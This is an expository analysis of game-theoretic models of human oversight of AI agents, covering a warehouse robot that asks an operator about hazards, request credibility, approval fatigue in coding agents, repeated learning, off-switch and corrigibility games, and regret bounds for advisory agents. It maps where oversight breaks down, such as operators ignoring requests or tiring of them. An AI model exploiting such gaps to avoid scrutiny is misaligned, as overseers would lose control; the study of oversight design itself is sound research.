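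The credibility of a request therefore depends mostly on convention here. The robot has no motive to lie, but its request is useless unless the operator knows that the robot asks only about hazards.

### The operator who ignores the request

Tong's alternative to the team optimum is the human who does not update on being asked, whom we met in the file deletion game. She may not know the agent's rule, she may not believe the signal, or the interface may not present the request as a warning. She decides from her prior expectation alone. If she minds accidents, the retrieval is worth

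$$0.7 \cdot 430 + 0.3 \cdot (-840) = 301 - 252 = +49$$

to her on average, so she lets it go ahead. The robot can predict this. A request would cost 100 without preventing anything, so the robot doesn't ask, even when it has found a hazard. In the file deletion game, ignoring the request made no difference to what the human did, but here it loses the entire gain of 96.

The operator would oversee if a hazard were likely enough for her to distrust the proposal without any warning. Setting her prior expectation equal to $-c_{\text{ov}}$ gives the threshold

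$$q^* = \frac{f_{1L} + c_{\text{ov}}}{f_{1L} - f_{1H}} = \frac{430}{1270} \approx 0.34.$$

If $q$ is above $q^*$, the operator stops any retrieval the robot asks about. The robot then asks only about hazards, provided $b$ is above $b^*$, and the pair does as well as under the best joint rule. If $q$ is at or below $q^*$ and $b$ is above $b^*$, the pair does worse than under that rule. When there is a hazard, the retrieval goes ahead even though the robot knows about it and asking would be worthwhile if the operator understood the request. The warehouse is just inside this region, with a $q$ of 0.30.

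She can therefore be better off in a more dangerous warehouse. When the chance of a hazard is 30 per cent, she is mildly confident in the proposal, and that is enough to make the robot's warnings useless. If the chance rises to 35 per cent, her prior expectation falls to −14.5, so she stops whatever the robot asks about, and the robot starts to ask. The average payoff when she minds accidents rises from 49 to $0.65 \cdot 430 - 0.35 \cdot 100 = 244.5$.

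A cost of overseeing makes the problem worse. If $c_{\text{ov}}$ were 200, the team's threshold would rise from 0.12 to 0.16, but $q^*$ would rise from 0.34 to 0.50. She would then check on her own judgement only if a hazard were at least about as likely as not.

### How much she has to overlook

Tong compares an operator who draws every valid conclusion from a request with one who draws none. Most people are probably somewhere in between. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, describe such people with a parameter $\chi$ between 0 and 1. A person with $\chi = 0$ fully understands how other people's actions depend on what they know, and a person with $\chi = 1$ ignores the connection. If the robot asks only about hazards, an operator with parameter $\chi$ who receives a request believes there is a hazard with probability

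$$(1 - \chi) \cdot 1 + \chi \cdot 0.3 = 1 - 0.7\chi.$$

She stops the retrieval if this is above $q^*$, which is true for any $\chi$ below about 0.94. So the failure occurs only if she overlooks almost everything she could infer from a request. If hazards are rarer, less neglect is enough to cause it, because her prior is lower. But even for extremely rare hazards, $\chi$ would have to be at least 0.66.

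Eyster and Rabin fitted their model to experiments on auctions, trade and voting, among others. Any $\chi$ between 0 and 0.6 fitted the data better than full rationality, except in one condition of one experiment. An operator with a $\chi$ in that range would stop the hazardous retrieval, so the warehouse example seems to require unusually severe neglect. But this depends on the stakes. If an accident cost her an average of 300 instead of 840, she would have to be 59 per cent sure of a hazard before stopping the retrieval, and a $\chi$ of 0.59 would be enough to make her ignore the request.

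The order of events probably matters too. In Tong's game the two parties formally move at the same time. An operator who must choose between trusting and overseeing before she sees a request should reason that her choice matters only if the robot asks, and that it asks only about hazards. Cohen and Li (2022), in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, argue that people often fail to draw such conclusions from hypothetical events but do draw them from events they have observed. In one example, two people each decide whether to trade, and one knows when the trade would be bad for him. The other may agree to a losing trade if they decide simultaneously, but if she first sees that he has accepted, she can work out that the trade must be bad for her.

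A voting experiment in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) supports this distinction. To vote well, subjects had to consider what it would mean for their own vote to be decisive. Between 50 and 80 per cent behaved non-optimally, depending on the feedback they received, mainly because they had trouble extracting information from hypothetical events. If this carries over to human oversight of AI agents, an interface that shows the operator a request and then waits for her decision should fail less often than one where she sets a standing level of trust in advance. But voting in a laboratory differs from supervising a robot, so this is a plausible guess.

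### Requests that carry little information

Some software already makes requests that tell the human almost nothing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode in which it asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Anthropic cites this figure to support a product that asks less often, and it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But a prompt triggered by the type of command, regardless of what the agent knows about it, resembles the "always ask" rule in the table above, and even a perfectly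 rational user learns nothing from it about the agent's private information.

Tong's robot never raises a false alarm, because it knows for certain whether there is a hazard. If its inspection were imperfect, it would sometimes ask the operator about safe retrievals. Each request about a real hazard gains the pair 320 on average, and each false alarm loses them 315, so asking is worthwhile as long as there is no more than about one false alarm for every real hazard. If 30 per cent of retrievals are hazardous, the robot can raise false alarms on up to 44 per cent of the safe ones before asking stops being worthwhile. If 1 per cent are hazardous, that limit falls to 1 per cent. The frequency of hazards therefore matters when the robot makes mistakes, although it does not appear in Tong's threshold.

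The operator in this calculation knows the false alarm rate and responds rationally, so she keeps stopping retrievals until false alarms outnumber hazards by almost two to one. Real operators may start ignoring alarms sooner. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible, and that the many false alarms can make operators respond more slowly and less often, which is known as the cry wolf phenomenon. The evidence from driving is mixed. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low, and some earlier simulator studies had found similar compliance at different false alarm rates.

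### One context and two independent types

Tong calls the model a contextual bandit, but the context plays little part in these results because the analysis holds it fixed. A different shelf would have its own payoffs and thresholds, calculated in the same way.

The threshold $b^*$ also owes its simple form to the assumption that the two types are independent. If they are correlated, what matters is the probability that the operator minds accidents given that there is a hazard. Suppose, as before, that half of all operators mind accidents and 30 per cent of retrievals are hazardous, but that the hazards are unevenly distributed:

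- If operators who mind accidents face a hazard 5 per cent of the time and the others 55 per cent, a robot that finds a hazard should conclude that the operator minds with a probability of only $0.025/0.3 \approx 0.08$. This is below 0.12, so it shouldn't ask.
- If the percentages are the other way round, the probability is about 0.92 and the robot should ask. The operator who minds accidents now expects $0.45 \cdot 430 - 0.55 \cdot 840 = -268.5$ from a retrieval. She stops whatever the robot asks about, even if she ignores what the request implies.

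The overall frequencies are the same in both cases, but the region of avoidable harm disappears in both, for opposite reasons. Tong leaves the general analysis of correlated types as an open problem.

With more types, a computer can still find the optimum by comparing every combination, but there is no longer a simple formula. Ten types on each side give $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million, which is easy to check. A request also becomes harder to interpret, because the human has to give the same answer to every agent type that asks.

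### If the robot could withdraw its proposal

Tong's agent can only play or ask, whereas the agent in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model can also switch itself off. When the operator ignores requests, the robot goes ahead with a hazardous retrieval because asking, its only alternative, carries a penalty of 100 and achieves nothing. A real robot that expected to topple a stack could presumably leave the load on the shelf.

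The following check adds that option to Tong's example and is not part of the preprint. Let $v$ be the value of a hazardous retrieval to the operator who doesn't mind accidents. Tong assumes only that $v$ is at least 0. Given a hazard and even odds on the operator's type, the robot's options have these average payoffs:

| The robot's move | Average payoff given a hazard |
|---|---|
| Play | $0.5v - 420$ |
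| Ask an operator who understands the request | $0.5v - 100$ |
| Ask an operator who ignores it | $0.5v - 520$ |
| Withdraw the proposal | $0$ |

Asking an operator who understands is better than withdrawing only if $v$ is above 200. This is a demanding condition because nine in ten hazardous retrievals end in an accident, and she would have to want the load enough for the attempt to be worth more than 200 to her on average despite those accidents.

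The option to withdraw also changes what is lost when requests aren't credible:

- If $v$ is at most 200, nothing is lost. The robot does at least as well by withdrawing, and the operator doesn't need to understand anything.
- If $v$ is between 200 and 840, a robot whose operator ignores requests withdraws, and the pair loses $0.5v - 100$ per hazard compared with a credible request. For a $v$ of 400, this comes to 100 per hazard, or 30 a round.
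- If $v$ is 840 or more, the robot does at least as well by playing as by withdrawing, and the pair loses the full 96 a round.

So Tong's figure of 96 is the largest loss that a lack of credibility can cause in this example once the robot can withdraw. Garber and colleagues' argument for requiring an agent to ask still applies, because a robot that silently withdraws never gives the operator a chance to say that she wanted the load anyway.

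With this third move, the advantage of a credible request over the robot's next best option is

$$\min\big\{\, b\,|f_{1H}|,\; (1-b)\,v \,\big\} - c_{\text{ask}},$$

if overseeing is free. This is the formula from the Off-Switch Game minus the cost of asking. Once the robot has found a hazard, the only thing it doesn't know is how much the operator would mind, which is also the only uncertainty in the Off-Switch Game.

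The formula also implies that the robot should not ask if it is confident enough that the operator minds accidents. Tong's game has no such limit, so the robot should ask whenever she is likely enough to mind, even if it is certain that she does. If the robot can withdraw and $v$ is 400, it should ask only if the probability that she minds is between 0.12 and 0.75. Above 0.75, it does better to leave the load on the shelf without interrupting her.

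## The same oversight problem over repeated rounds

In a single round, an operator who trusts the robot too much loses one load. If the robot makes the same kind of retrieval every day, she can see how the earlier ones turned out and should eventually trust it less. Tong works out how long this takes and when the robot can usefully shorten that time by asking.

### What carries over between rounds

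Both types stay the same in every round, so the hazard must affect every retrieval of this kind, as racking that flexes under a fast pull would, rather than being a fault in one shelf. The physical state resets between rounds, so a toppled stack is back in place the next morning, but beliefs carry over because both parties see every request, every decision to oversee and every outcome.

The operator learns about the hazard from the outcomes, because accidents are more common if there is one. The robot learns nothing from them, because it already knows whether there is a hazard and sees only that a stack has fallen, not how much that matters to her. Its only evidence about her type is whether she stops a retrieval when the robot asks her. As long as she trusts it every time, its estimate of the probability that she minds accidents stays at $b = 0.5$.

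Because this evidence is public, each party can work out what the other has inferred from it. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) uses such common knowledge to turn a team problem into a problem with one decision maker, a coordinator who, as in the one-round game, knows only what all parties know. In the paper's example, two controllers each see one shared and one private signal, both two-valued, and then choose between two actions. Comparing all pairs of complete strategies takes 256 evaluations. The coordinator can handle each value of the shared signal separately, comparing 16 pairs of prescriptions for each, so 32 evaluations are enough.

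Over many rounds, the coordinator uses new evidence to update its belief about facts it can't see. In Tong's game, those facts are the two types, which never change, but the coordinator's prescriptions affect how much it learns about them. If the operator stops a retrieval, there is no outcome to learn from, and if the robot never asks, she has no chance to reveal whether she minds accidents. The best rule for the current round alone may therefore leave the pair less informed in later rounds.

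### Learning by watching outcomes

Suppose there is a hazard, but the operator thinks it unlikely and ignores requests. Asking would achieve nothing, so the robot goes ahead every time, and she watches what happens. Let $O_H(o)$ and $O_L(o)$ be the probabilities of outcome $o$ with and without a hazard. Bayes' rule multiplies her odds of a hazard, $q/(1-q)$, by the ratio of these two probabilities after each retrieval. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition:

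$$\log\frac{q_n}{1-q_n} = \log\frac{q_{n-1}}{1-q_{n-1}} + \log\frac{O_H(o_n)}{O_L(o_n)}.$$

Her log-odds are therefore a random walk. An accident moves them up and a clean retrieval moves them down, but if there really is a hazard, they rise on average. The average step is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities,

$$\eta = \sum_o O_H(o) \log\frac{O_H(o)}{O_L(o)},$$

which measures how much evidence one retrieval provides.

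She starts to oversee once her belief exceeds the threshold $q^*$ from the one-round game. Let $L$ be the distance in log-odds from her starting belief to that threshold, and $M$ the largest possible upward step. When she crosses the threshold, the walk has climbed at least $L$ and at most $L + M$, because the last step can't overshoot by more than its own length. By a theorem of Abraham Wald, the expected climb equals the average step times the expected number of steps. If $\tau$ is the number of retrievals she watches before she starts to oversee, it follows that

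$$\frac{L}{\eta} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\tau] \;\le\; \frac{L+M}{\eta}.$$

Suppose, using invented rates, that 30 per cent of retrievals end in an incident if there is a hazard and 10 per cent if there isn't. The operator's starting belief in a hazard is 0.10. If the payoff is 1,065 for a clean retrieval and −5,285 for an incident, the expected payoff is still −840 with a hazard and +430 without one, so the threshold is still 0.34.

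| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the threshold, $L$ | $\ln(0.34/0.66) - \ln(0.10/0.90)$ | 1.53 |
| Evidence per retrieval, $\eta$ | $0.3 \ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 \ln(0.7/0.9)$ | 0.154 |
| Largest upward step, $M$ | $\ln(0.3/0.1)$ | 1.10 |
| Lower bound on $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ | $1.53/0.154$ | 9.9 |
| Upper bound on $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ | $(1.53+1.10)/0.154$ | 17.1 |

So she should expect to see roughly 10 to 17 harmful retrievals before she starts overseeing. The pair loses an average of 840 on each, or about 8,000 to 14,000 in total.

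The wait also varies a lot. She changes her mind at the second incident if it comes by the fourth retrieval, at the third if it comes by the tenth, and at the fourth if it comes by the fifteenth. She has a 35 per cent chance of changing her mind within four retrievals, and about a one in six chance of still trusting the robot after twenty.

If incidents are rarer, she waits longer but sees about the same number of them. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per cent instead of 30 and 10, and the same starting belief and threshold, the bounds rise to about 1,180 and 2,020 retrievals. The expected number of incidents goes from between 3.0 and 5.1 to between 3.5 and 6.1. So learning by watching is acceptable only if she can tolerate several incidents of the kind she is learning about.

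After an unlucky run of incidents, she could also wrongly conclude that there is a hazard. This does no harm in Tong's game, because a robot that knows the retrieval is safe doesn't ask, and she can only stop a retrieval it has asked about.

### Why the bound does not cover the warehouse

The bound holds only if every outcome that can occur with a hazard can also occur without one, and vice versa. In Tong's warehouse, a safe retrieval never topples a stack or drops a load, so a single accident proves there is a hazard. $\eta$ and $M$ are then infinite, so the formula gives no useful answer.

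A hazardous retrieval ends in an accident nine times in ten, so the operator will watch $1/0.9 \approx 1.1$ retrievals on average before she knows about the hazard. The failure that looks serious in the one-round game would therefore last for about one accident when the game is repeated. It can last much longer if the hazard is subtle enough that its accidents look like bad luck.

### Asking now to be believed later

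A request the operator will ignore is useless in a one-round game, but over many rounds it may still be worthwhile if she later draws the right conclusion from it. Tong assumes that she decides whether to trust or oversee based on her belief at the start of the round, and takes the request into account only from the next round on.

Suppose the robot asks in every round when there is a hazard and never asks when there is none. The first request comes too late to prevent that day's retrieval, but it makes the operator certain of the hazard. From the second round on, an operator who minds accidents stops whatever the robot asks about. For the case where there is a hazard, the table shows how this changes the payoff in each round compared with never asking.

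| | First round | Each later round |
|---|---|---|
| She minds accidents | $-c_{\text{ask}}$ | $\lvert f_{1H}\rvert - c_{\text{ov}} - c_{\text{ask}}$ |
| She doesn't | $-c_{\text{ask}}$ | $-c_{\text{ask}}$ |

Let $\gamma$ again be the discount on future rewards. The robot pays for a request in every round with either type of operator, which comes to $c_{\text{ask}}/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The benefit starts one round later and arises only with the operator who minds accidents, so its expected value is $b\,\gamma\,(|f_{1H}| - c_{\text{ov}})/(1-\gamma)$. The overall gain is therefore

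$$\frac{b\,\gamma\,(|f_{1H}| - c_{\text{ov}}) - c_{\text{ask}}}{1-\gamma},$$

which is positive if

$$b > b^{**} = \frac{c_{\text{ask}}}{\gamma\,(|f_{1H}| - c_{\text{ov}})} = \frac{b^*}{\gamma}.$$

This threshold is the one-round threshold divided by the discount factor $\gamma$. With the warehouse payoffs and a $\gamma$ of 0.9, it is 0.13, up from 0.12 in the one-round case. If $\gamma$ were 0.5, it would be 0.24, because the pair would care much less about the accidents that the first request prevents. At even odds and a $\gamma$ of 0.9, the policy gains $(378 - 100)/0.1 = 2{,}780$ over never asking.

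### Whether asking beats waiting

Never asking is a weak alternative, because the retrievals then go ahead forever, however many loads fall. A more natural alternative is to wait until the outcomes have convinced the operator and then ask in every round. Tong leaves the general comparison unresolved, because it depends on the whole distribution of the waiting time, but we can work out which is better for the two examples here.

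In the warehouse, waiting to ask is better. Suppose the operator minds accidents and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Asking at once loses an extra 100 in the first round, and nine times in ten the first retrieval ends in an accident that would have convinced her anyway. Otherwise, the request saves 740 in each later round until the first accident. The expected saving is about 73, less than the 100 lost. If she doesn't mind accidents, the extra requests are a pure loss.

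With incident rates of 30 and 10 per cent, asking at once is better. One incident raises her belief only from 0.10 to 0.25, so a single retrieval never convinces her. If she minds accidents, the first request saves at least the second round's loss, worth $0.9 \cdot 740 = 666$, and reduces the payoff by 100. If she is equally likely to mind accidents or not, asking at once gains at least 188 on average after subtracting the wasted requests. Asking early therefore helps most when the outcomes would take a long time to convince her.

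Under Tong's policy, the robot also asks more often than it needs to, because it keeps asking an operator who always lets the retrieval go ahead. By the second round she is certain of the hazard, so if she still allows the retrieval, she doesn't mind accidents and the robot can stop asking. If it does stop, asking an operator who doesn't mind loses $100 + 0.9 \cdot 100 = 190$ instead of 1,000, while asking one who does mind still gains 6,560 over never asking. The threshold for $b$ falls to $190/6750 \approx 0.03$, well below even the one-round threshold of 0.12. In repeated play, it can be worth asking an operator who probably doesn't mind, because the robot can use what it learns about her in every later round. So $b^{**}$ is the threshold for one particular policy, and a better policy can be worthwhile below it.

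The assumption that she updates one round late matters more than any of these numbers. It is reasonable if she missed the first warning because she had set her level of trust in advance. But if she never treats requests as evidence, she can learn only from the outcomes, however many requests she receives.

Repeated requests can also tire her. Tong uses the same $c_{\text{ask}}$ for every request and assumes that she judges each one equally well. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a model of approval requests from coding agents, each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention and makes her more likely to approve without looking. Safety is then highest when the agent asks about only some of its actions, so a policy that asks more can be less safe. These results come from modelling on scored data, not from experiments with reviewers, but they identify a drawback of Tong's policy of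 asking in every round.

### Reaching an understanding without agreeing on one first

Tong's operator can interpret a request because she knows which situations lead the robot to ask. Two parties might also develop such a convention through repeated play. The closest work since Tong's preprint is *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), on a repeated game where only the human has private information. In each round she has a new preference and takes an action. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then see a shared reward. She has to choose actions that earn some reward themselves and also show the assistant what she wants.

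The benchmark is the best fixed pair of rules in hindsight, one for the human and one for the assistant. The number of such pairs grows exponentially, and with ten preferences and five actions on each side there are $5^{10} \cdot 5^5$, or about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use the mathematical structure of the problem to avoid searching through them all. In their solution, the human calculates a good pair, follows her own rule from it and changes that rule rarely. The assistant learns by trial and error which responses work, and adapts quickly whenever she changes her rule.

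The pair is guaranteed at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63 per cent) of the benchmark's total reward, minus a shortfall that grows like $T^{3/4}$. If the parties start with a shared code that links sequences of her actions to the assistant's rules, the shortfall grows only like $\sqrt{T}$. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage with a shortfall of this kind, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

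So a shared reward and enough rounds can partly make up for the lack of an agreed convention. But the result doesn't carry over directly to Tong's game, because the assistant's trial and error depends on seeing the reward. The agent in Tong's game never sees it and, like the human, has private information.

### Correlated types and lasting states

Nobody appears to have solved the open problems in Tong's preprint as of early October 2026. The optimal policy for repeated rounds, which would combine watching and asking, is unknown, as is whether it has a simple threshold. If the types are correlated, describing the common belief takes three numbers instead of the two, $b$ and $q$, because an operator who minds accidents and one who doesn't would have different beliefs about the hazard. When the operator stops a retrieval, she would then reveal something about both types at once.

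Tong also leaves open a version with physical states, in which the robot's private information includes how its actions change the state. The evidence per retrieval, $\eta$, would then depend on where the robot is. A hazard might be obvious in a full aisle and invisible in an empty one, so it could be worth moving the robot just to let the operator see what happens. Accidents could also do lasting damage, whereas in Tong's game no damage carries over to the next round.

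Overman and Bayati do include lasting states, but neither party in their game has a private type. In their game, switching the agent off is permanent, while in Tong's it lasts one round. If the human wrongly stops a safe retrieval, the warehouse loses 430 for the day, but if that also ended all future retrievals, it would lose 4,300 at a $\gamma$ of 0.9. Overman and Bayati prove that if each human correction loses at most $\varepsilon$ compared with letting the agent continue, the total loss is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, so their guarantee covers a permanent shutdown only if shutting down is nearly as good as continuing.

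Their experiments also show that two learners can coordinate in such a game. In one test, an agent crosses a grid on which lava has appeared since its training, and the human's corrections are random moves that avoid the lava. The share of unsafe moves fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. In a second test, language models with 30 billion parameters played both the agent and the human in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked in 99.4 per cent of risky situations and 3.9 per cent of safe ones.

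However, both players learned from the same reward, and neither had a private type to reveal. They could also make thousands of mistakes in simulation without real consequences. An operator who learns from real accidents can't do that, so we can't infer from the experiments how quickly she would learn which requests to trust.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends Garber and colleagues' game to many steps, and shutdown is again permanent. The agent's objective includes a penalty that depends on how reversible an action is, and no move may increase the expected loss of human control compared with doing nothing. This builds caution about lasting harm into the agent's goals. Tong's open question is instead how much a request is worth when it can both prevent such harm and teach each party something about the other.

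## An agent that advises and a human who decides

In the file deletion game and in Tong's warehouse, the parties know what each combination of private facts is worth, and are unsure only which combination they face. A doctor starting to work with a new diagnostic program, by contrast, has to learn from her patients' outcomes what its alerts are worth, and the program can use only those same outcomes to learn which alerts help her. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that this learning can take far longer than it would for a single decision maker with all the information, mainly because of what the agent can't find out about the human.

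Some programs already advise people who make the final decision. COMPAS gives judges a risk score for each defendant, and other programs warn doctors of a coming cardiac arrest or grade photographs of the eye for diabetic damage. Doctors who receive cardiac arrest warnings have reported that they learned to interpret them only over time.

### Two private lists of policies

In each round, the agent sends a recommendation, the human chooses one of $K$ actions, and both see the reward $r_t$. The agent has a list of $N_1$ policies, each of which turns its private context into a recommendation. The human has a list of $N_2$ policies, each of which turns a recommendation and her own private context into an action. Write $\mu(f, g)$ for the expected reward per round if the agent uses policy $f$ and the human uses policy $g$. The regret is then

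$$T \max_{f,\,g}\, \mu(f, g) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

so the benchmark is the team optimum among the pairs on the two lists. Bordt and von Luxburg look for guarantees that hold in the worst case, whatever the contexts, the rewards and the policies on the lists.

They model opacity by giving each party's learning algorithm only that party's own list. If the agent sends an alert and the patient does badly, the agent can't work out what the doctor would have done without the alert, and the doctor doesn't know which other recommendations the agent considered. However, the parties may agree on their algorithms before they see their lists, so they could set up a secret code to pass information about their lists through their choices. Bordt and von Luxburg think such codes are unrealistic for a doctor and a computer program, and they assume in their lower bound that the parties don't use them.

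The difficulty appears in the small game from Garber and colleagues' appendix, in which acting is worthwhile only if the two parties' numbers differ. Suppose the agent can now send the message "1" or "2". If it always reports its own number, the human should act when hers differs from the message. If it always reports the number it does not have, she should act when hers matches the message. Either code works perfectly, but if the agent uses one and the human assumes the other, she is wrong in every round. A party that tries out a new policy learns only how well it works with the other party's current policy.

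### The best and the simplest ways to learn

To measure what private information and opacity cost, Bordt and von Luxburg first remove both. If each party sees the whole context and both lists, the pair can run EXP4, the algorithm that weighs many policies at once, on all $N_1 N_2$ pairs of policies. The human could simply ignore the agent and do this herself. The parties can also share the work. The agent draws a recommendation with a probability equal to the total weight of the pairs that would send it. The human then looks only at those pairs, and draws an action in proportion to the weight behind it. Each action has the same probability under both methods, and the regret is at most

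$$\sqrt{2TK \ln(N_1 N_2)}.$$

For 10,000 rounds, two actions and 100 policies on each side, this is about 607, or 6 per cent of the rounds.

There is little room to improve on it. *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (Chase, Ito and Mehalel, 2025) proves that the best possible regret for one decision maker with $N$ policies is of order $\sqrt{TK \ln(N/K)}$. With two actions and 10,000 pairs, replacing $\ln N$ by $\ln(N/K)$ lowers the square root by only 4 per cent. The proof assumes an opponent who adapts the policies' advice to the learner's past choices. Bordt and von Luxburg's contexts are drawn independently, so the proof doesn't strictly rule out a better result in their setting.

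At the other extreme, the parties can accept private information and opacity, and try every pair of policies. Each party numbers its policies from 0 to 99, and they agree beforehand on a deterministic bandit algorithm that treats each of the 10,000 pairs as one action. If the algorithm selects number 4,207, the agent uses its policy 42 and the human uses her policy 7. The next selection depends only on past selections and rewards, which both parties know, so each can calculate it without communicating.

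This method learns about each pair separately. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{T N_1 N_2}$, which here is 10,000. Since no one can lose more than 10,000 in 10,000 rounds, the bound guarantees nothing. Regret would be much lower if it depended on the lengths of the lists only through their logarithms, as it does in the benchmark.

### Why good advice is hard to learn

For the agent's list, this is impossible in general. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that there is a constant $c > 0$ such that the worst-case regret is at least

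$$c\sqrt{T N_1},$$

even if there are only two actions and the human follows a single fixed policy, so that only the agent has anything to learn.

EXP4 learns quickly because it can use each outcome to evaluate every policy that would have chosen the same action. An adviser can learn this way only if it knows which action each of its other recommendations would have led to. In both proofs of the lower bound, the adviser lacks this knowledge.

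The first proof uses private information. Suppose the agent has 100 ways to display a scan, and its policy number $i$ always uses display $i$. The human's private context is a fresh row of 100 random zeros and ones, one for each display. Action 1 always gives a reward of 0, and action 2 always gives a reward of 1. The human looks up the entry for the display she is shown, and takes action 2 if it is 1 and action 1 if it is 0. The reward therefore equals that entry. If the agent uses display 37, it learns the entry for that display and nothing about the other 99. It therefore faces an ordinary bandit with 100 actions, for which every algorithm has a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{T N_1}$, even though the human has only two actions.

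In the second proof, both parties see the same context, a whole number between 1 and a very large $M$, but opacity has the same effect. The human has a private table with a row of 100 zeros and ones for every number, and she looks up her entry there. The agent doesn't know the table. If no number comes up twice, nothing the agent learns about one row helps it with the next. Over 10,000 rounds, the chance of any repeat is about 1 per cent if $M$ is 5 billion. If the table is random, the agent again faces a bandit with 100 actions, and the worst table must be at least as bad for it as an average one.

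In both examples, action 2 always pays 1, so a human who was free to ignore the agent could take action 2 in every round and would soon have no regret. The theorem excludes this by assuming that she takes only actions that her one policy suggests, which is a strange restriction for someone who is supposed to have the final say. Bordt and von Luxburg suggest randomizing both which action pays in each round and which recommendation each of the agent's policies sends. She then can't guess the right action, and she can't learn on the agent's behalf because she never knows which policy a recommendation came from. They write that they are convinced the bound would still hold, but they haven't proved it, so for now the theorem covers only an agent that advises a human with one fixed policy.

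For 10,000 rounds and 100 agent policies, $\sqrt{T N_1}$ is 1,000. The theorem doesn't specify the constant in front of it, so the bound is more useful for judging growth than exact size. If the agent's list of policies becomes four times as long, the pair needs about four times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

### Letting the human choose the agent's policy

The human, however, knows what each policy on her own list would have done with the recommendation she received. Bordt and von Luxburg's algorithm P2-EXP4 uses this knowledge. It adds a channel to the model through which the human tells the agent, at the start of each round, which policy to use. She needs to know only the policy's number, not what it does, so the agent remains opaque to her.

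She keeps a table with one row for each agent policy $i$, one column for each of her own policies $j$, and a weight $Q_{ij}$ for each pair. The weights are equal at the start and always add up to 1. In each round:

1. She draws an agent policy $i$ with a probability $q_i$ equal to the total weight in its row, and tells the agent to use it.
2. The agent observes its context and sends the recommendation that policy $i$ prescribes.
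3. She works out which action each of her own policies would take, given the recommendation and her context. She then draws an action $a$ with a probability $p_a$ equal to the share of the row's weight behind it.
4. She observes the reward $r$ and calculates the estimate $1 - \dfrac{1-r}{q_i\, p_a}$.
5. She records this estimate for every pair in row $i$ whose human policy would have taken action $a$, and records 1 for all other pairs.
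6. She multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta \hat{Y}}$, where $\hat{Y}$ is the number she recorded for that pair and $\eta$ is a learning rate, and rescales the table so that the weights again add up to 1.

The estimate can be very negative, but as in EXP4, dividing by the probability of the choice makes it correct on average.

Suppose that in the first round 60 of her 100 policies would treat the patient, and she treats him and receives a reward of 0.2. Then $q_i$ is 0.01, $p_a$ is 0.6, and the estimate is $1 - 0.8/0.006 \approx -132$. The learning rate that Bordt and von Luxburg prescribe is about 0.003 here, so the 60 pairs lose about a third of their weight relative to the others. She has gained evidence about 60 pairs from this patient, but would have gained evidence about 6,000 if she had also known the agent's list and context and 60 per cent of the whole table had favoured treatment.

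To prove a bound, Bordt and von Luxburg relabel the actions. They count "treat after agent policy 7" and "treat after agent policy 8" as different actions, which makes $K N_1 = 200$ actions in all. P2-EXP4 then updates its weights exactly as EXP4 would on the relabelled problem, so its regret is at most

$$\sqrt{2TK N_1 \ln(N_1 N_2)}.$$

This grows at the same rate in $T$ and $N_1$ as the lower bound. In our example, the two differ by a factor of about 6, ignoring the unknown constant.

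The bound comes to about 6,070, or ten times the benchmark, which is a weak guarantee for 10,000 rounds. If one of the two actions gives a reward of 1 in each round and the other gives 0, a human who tosses a coin collects a total reward of about 5,000, so her expected regret is at most 5,000. P2-EXP4's guarantee is better than that of coin tossing only after about 15,000 rounds.

The length of the agent's list affects the bound much more than the length of the human's. If the human had 10,000 policies instead of 100, the bound would rise from 6,070 to only about 7,430. If the agent had 10,000 and the human still had 100, it would rise to about 74,300. A designer who knows nothing more about the problem should therefore give the agent a short list. With five agent policies, the bound would be about 1,115.

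Bordt and von Luxburg point out that researchers often do something similar already. They train a few candidate programs on historical data and then test which one works best with doctors. The lower bound implies that no method can do much better without further assumptions.

The shortest list has one policy, such as always showing the judge a defendant's risk score. The agent then has nothing to learn, and the bound for the human alone is about 429. But the benchmark is then only the best that she can do with that score. Low regret would show only that judges have learned to use the score well, not that a risk score is the most useful thing to show them, a belief that Bordt and von Luxburg describe as a very strong prior.

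### When the parties can learn separately

P2-EXP4 makes the human responsible for all the learning. Bordt and von Luxburg also give a condition under which each party can learn on its own and both lists matter only through their logarithms. They call it policy space independence. It requires that for any two agent policies $f_1, f_2$ and any two human policies $g_1, g_2$,

$$\mu(f_1, g_1) - \mu(f_2, g_1) = \mu(f_1, g_2) - \mu(f_2, g_2).$$

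The difference in expected reward between two agent policies is the same whatever the human does. The expected reward is therefore the sum of two numbers, one that depends only on the agent's policy and one that depends only on the human's.

Each party then runs EXP4 on its own list, and the agent treats its recommendations as its actions. As one party learns, the rewards that the other sees will shift, but EXP4 tolerates arbitrary shifts, and under the condition they never change which policy is best. The total regret is the sum of the two parties' separate regrets, which is at most

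$$\sqrt{8T \max\{K, |\mathcal{M}|\}\, \ln \max\{N_1, N_2\}},$$

where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of possible recommendations. With two possible recommendations, each party contributes about 429, for a total of about 858.

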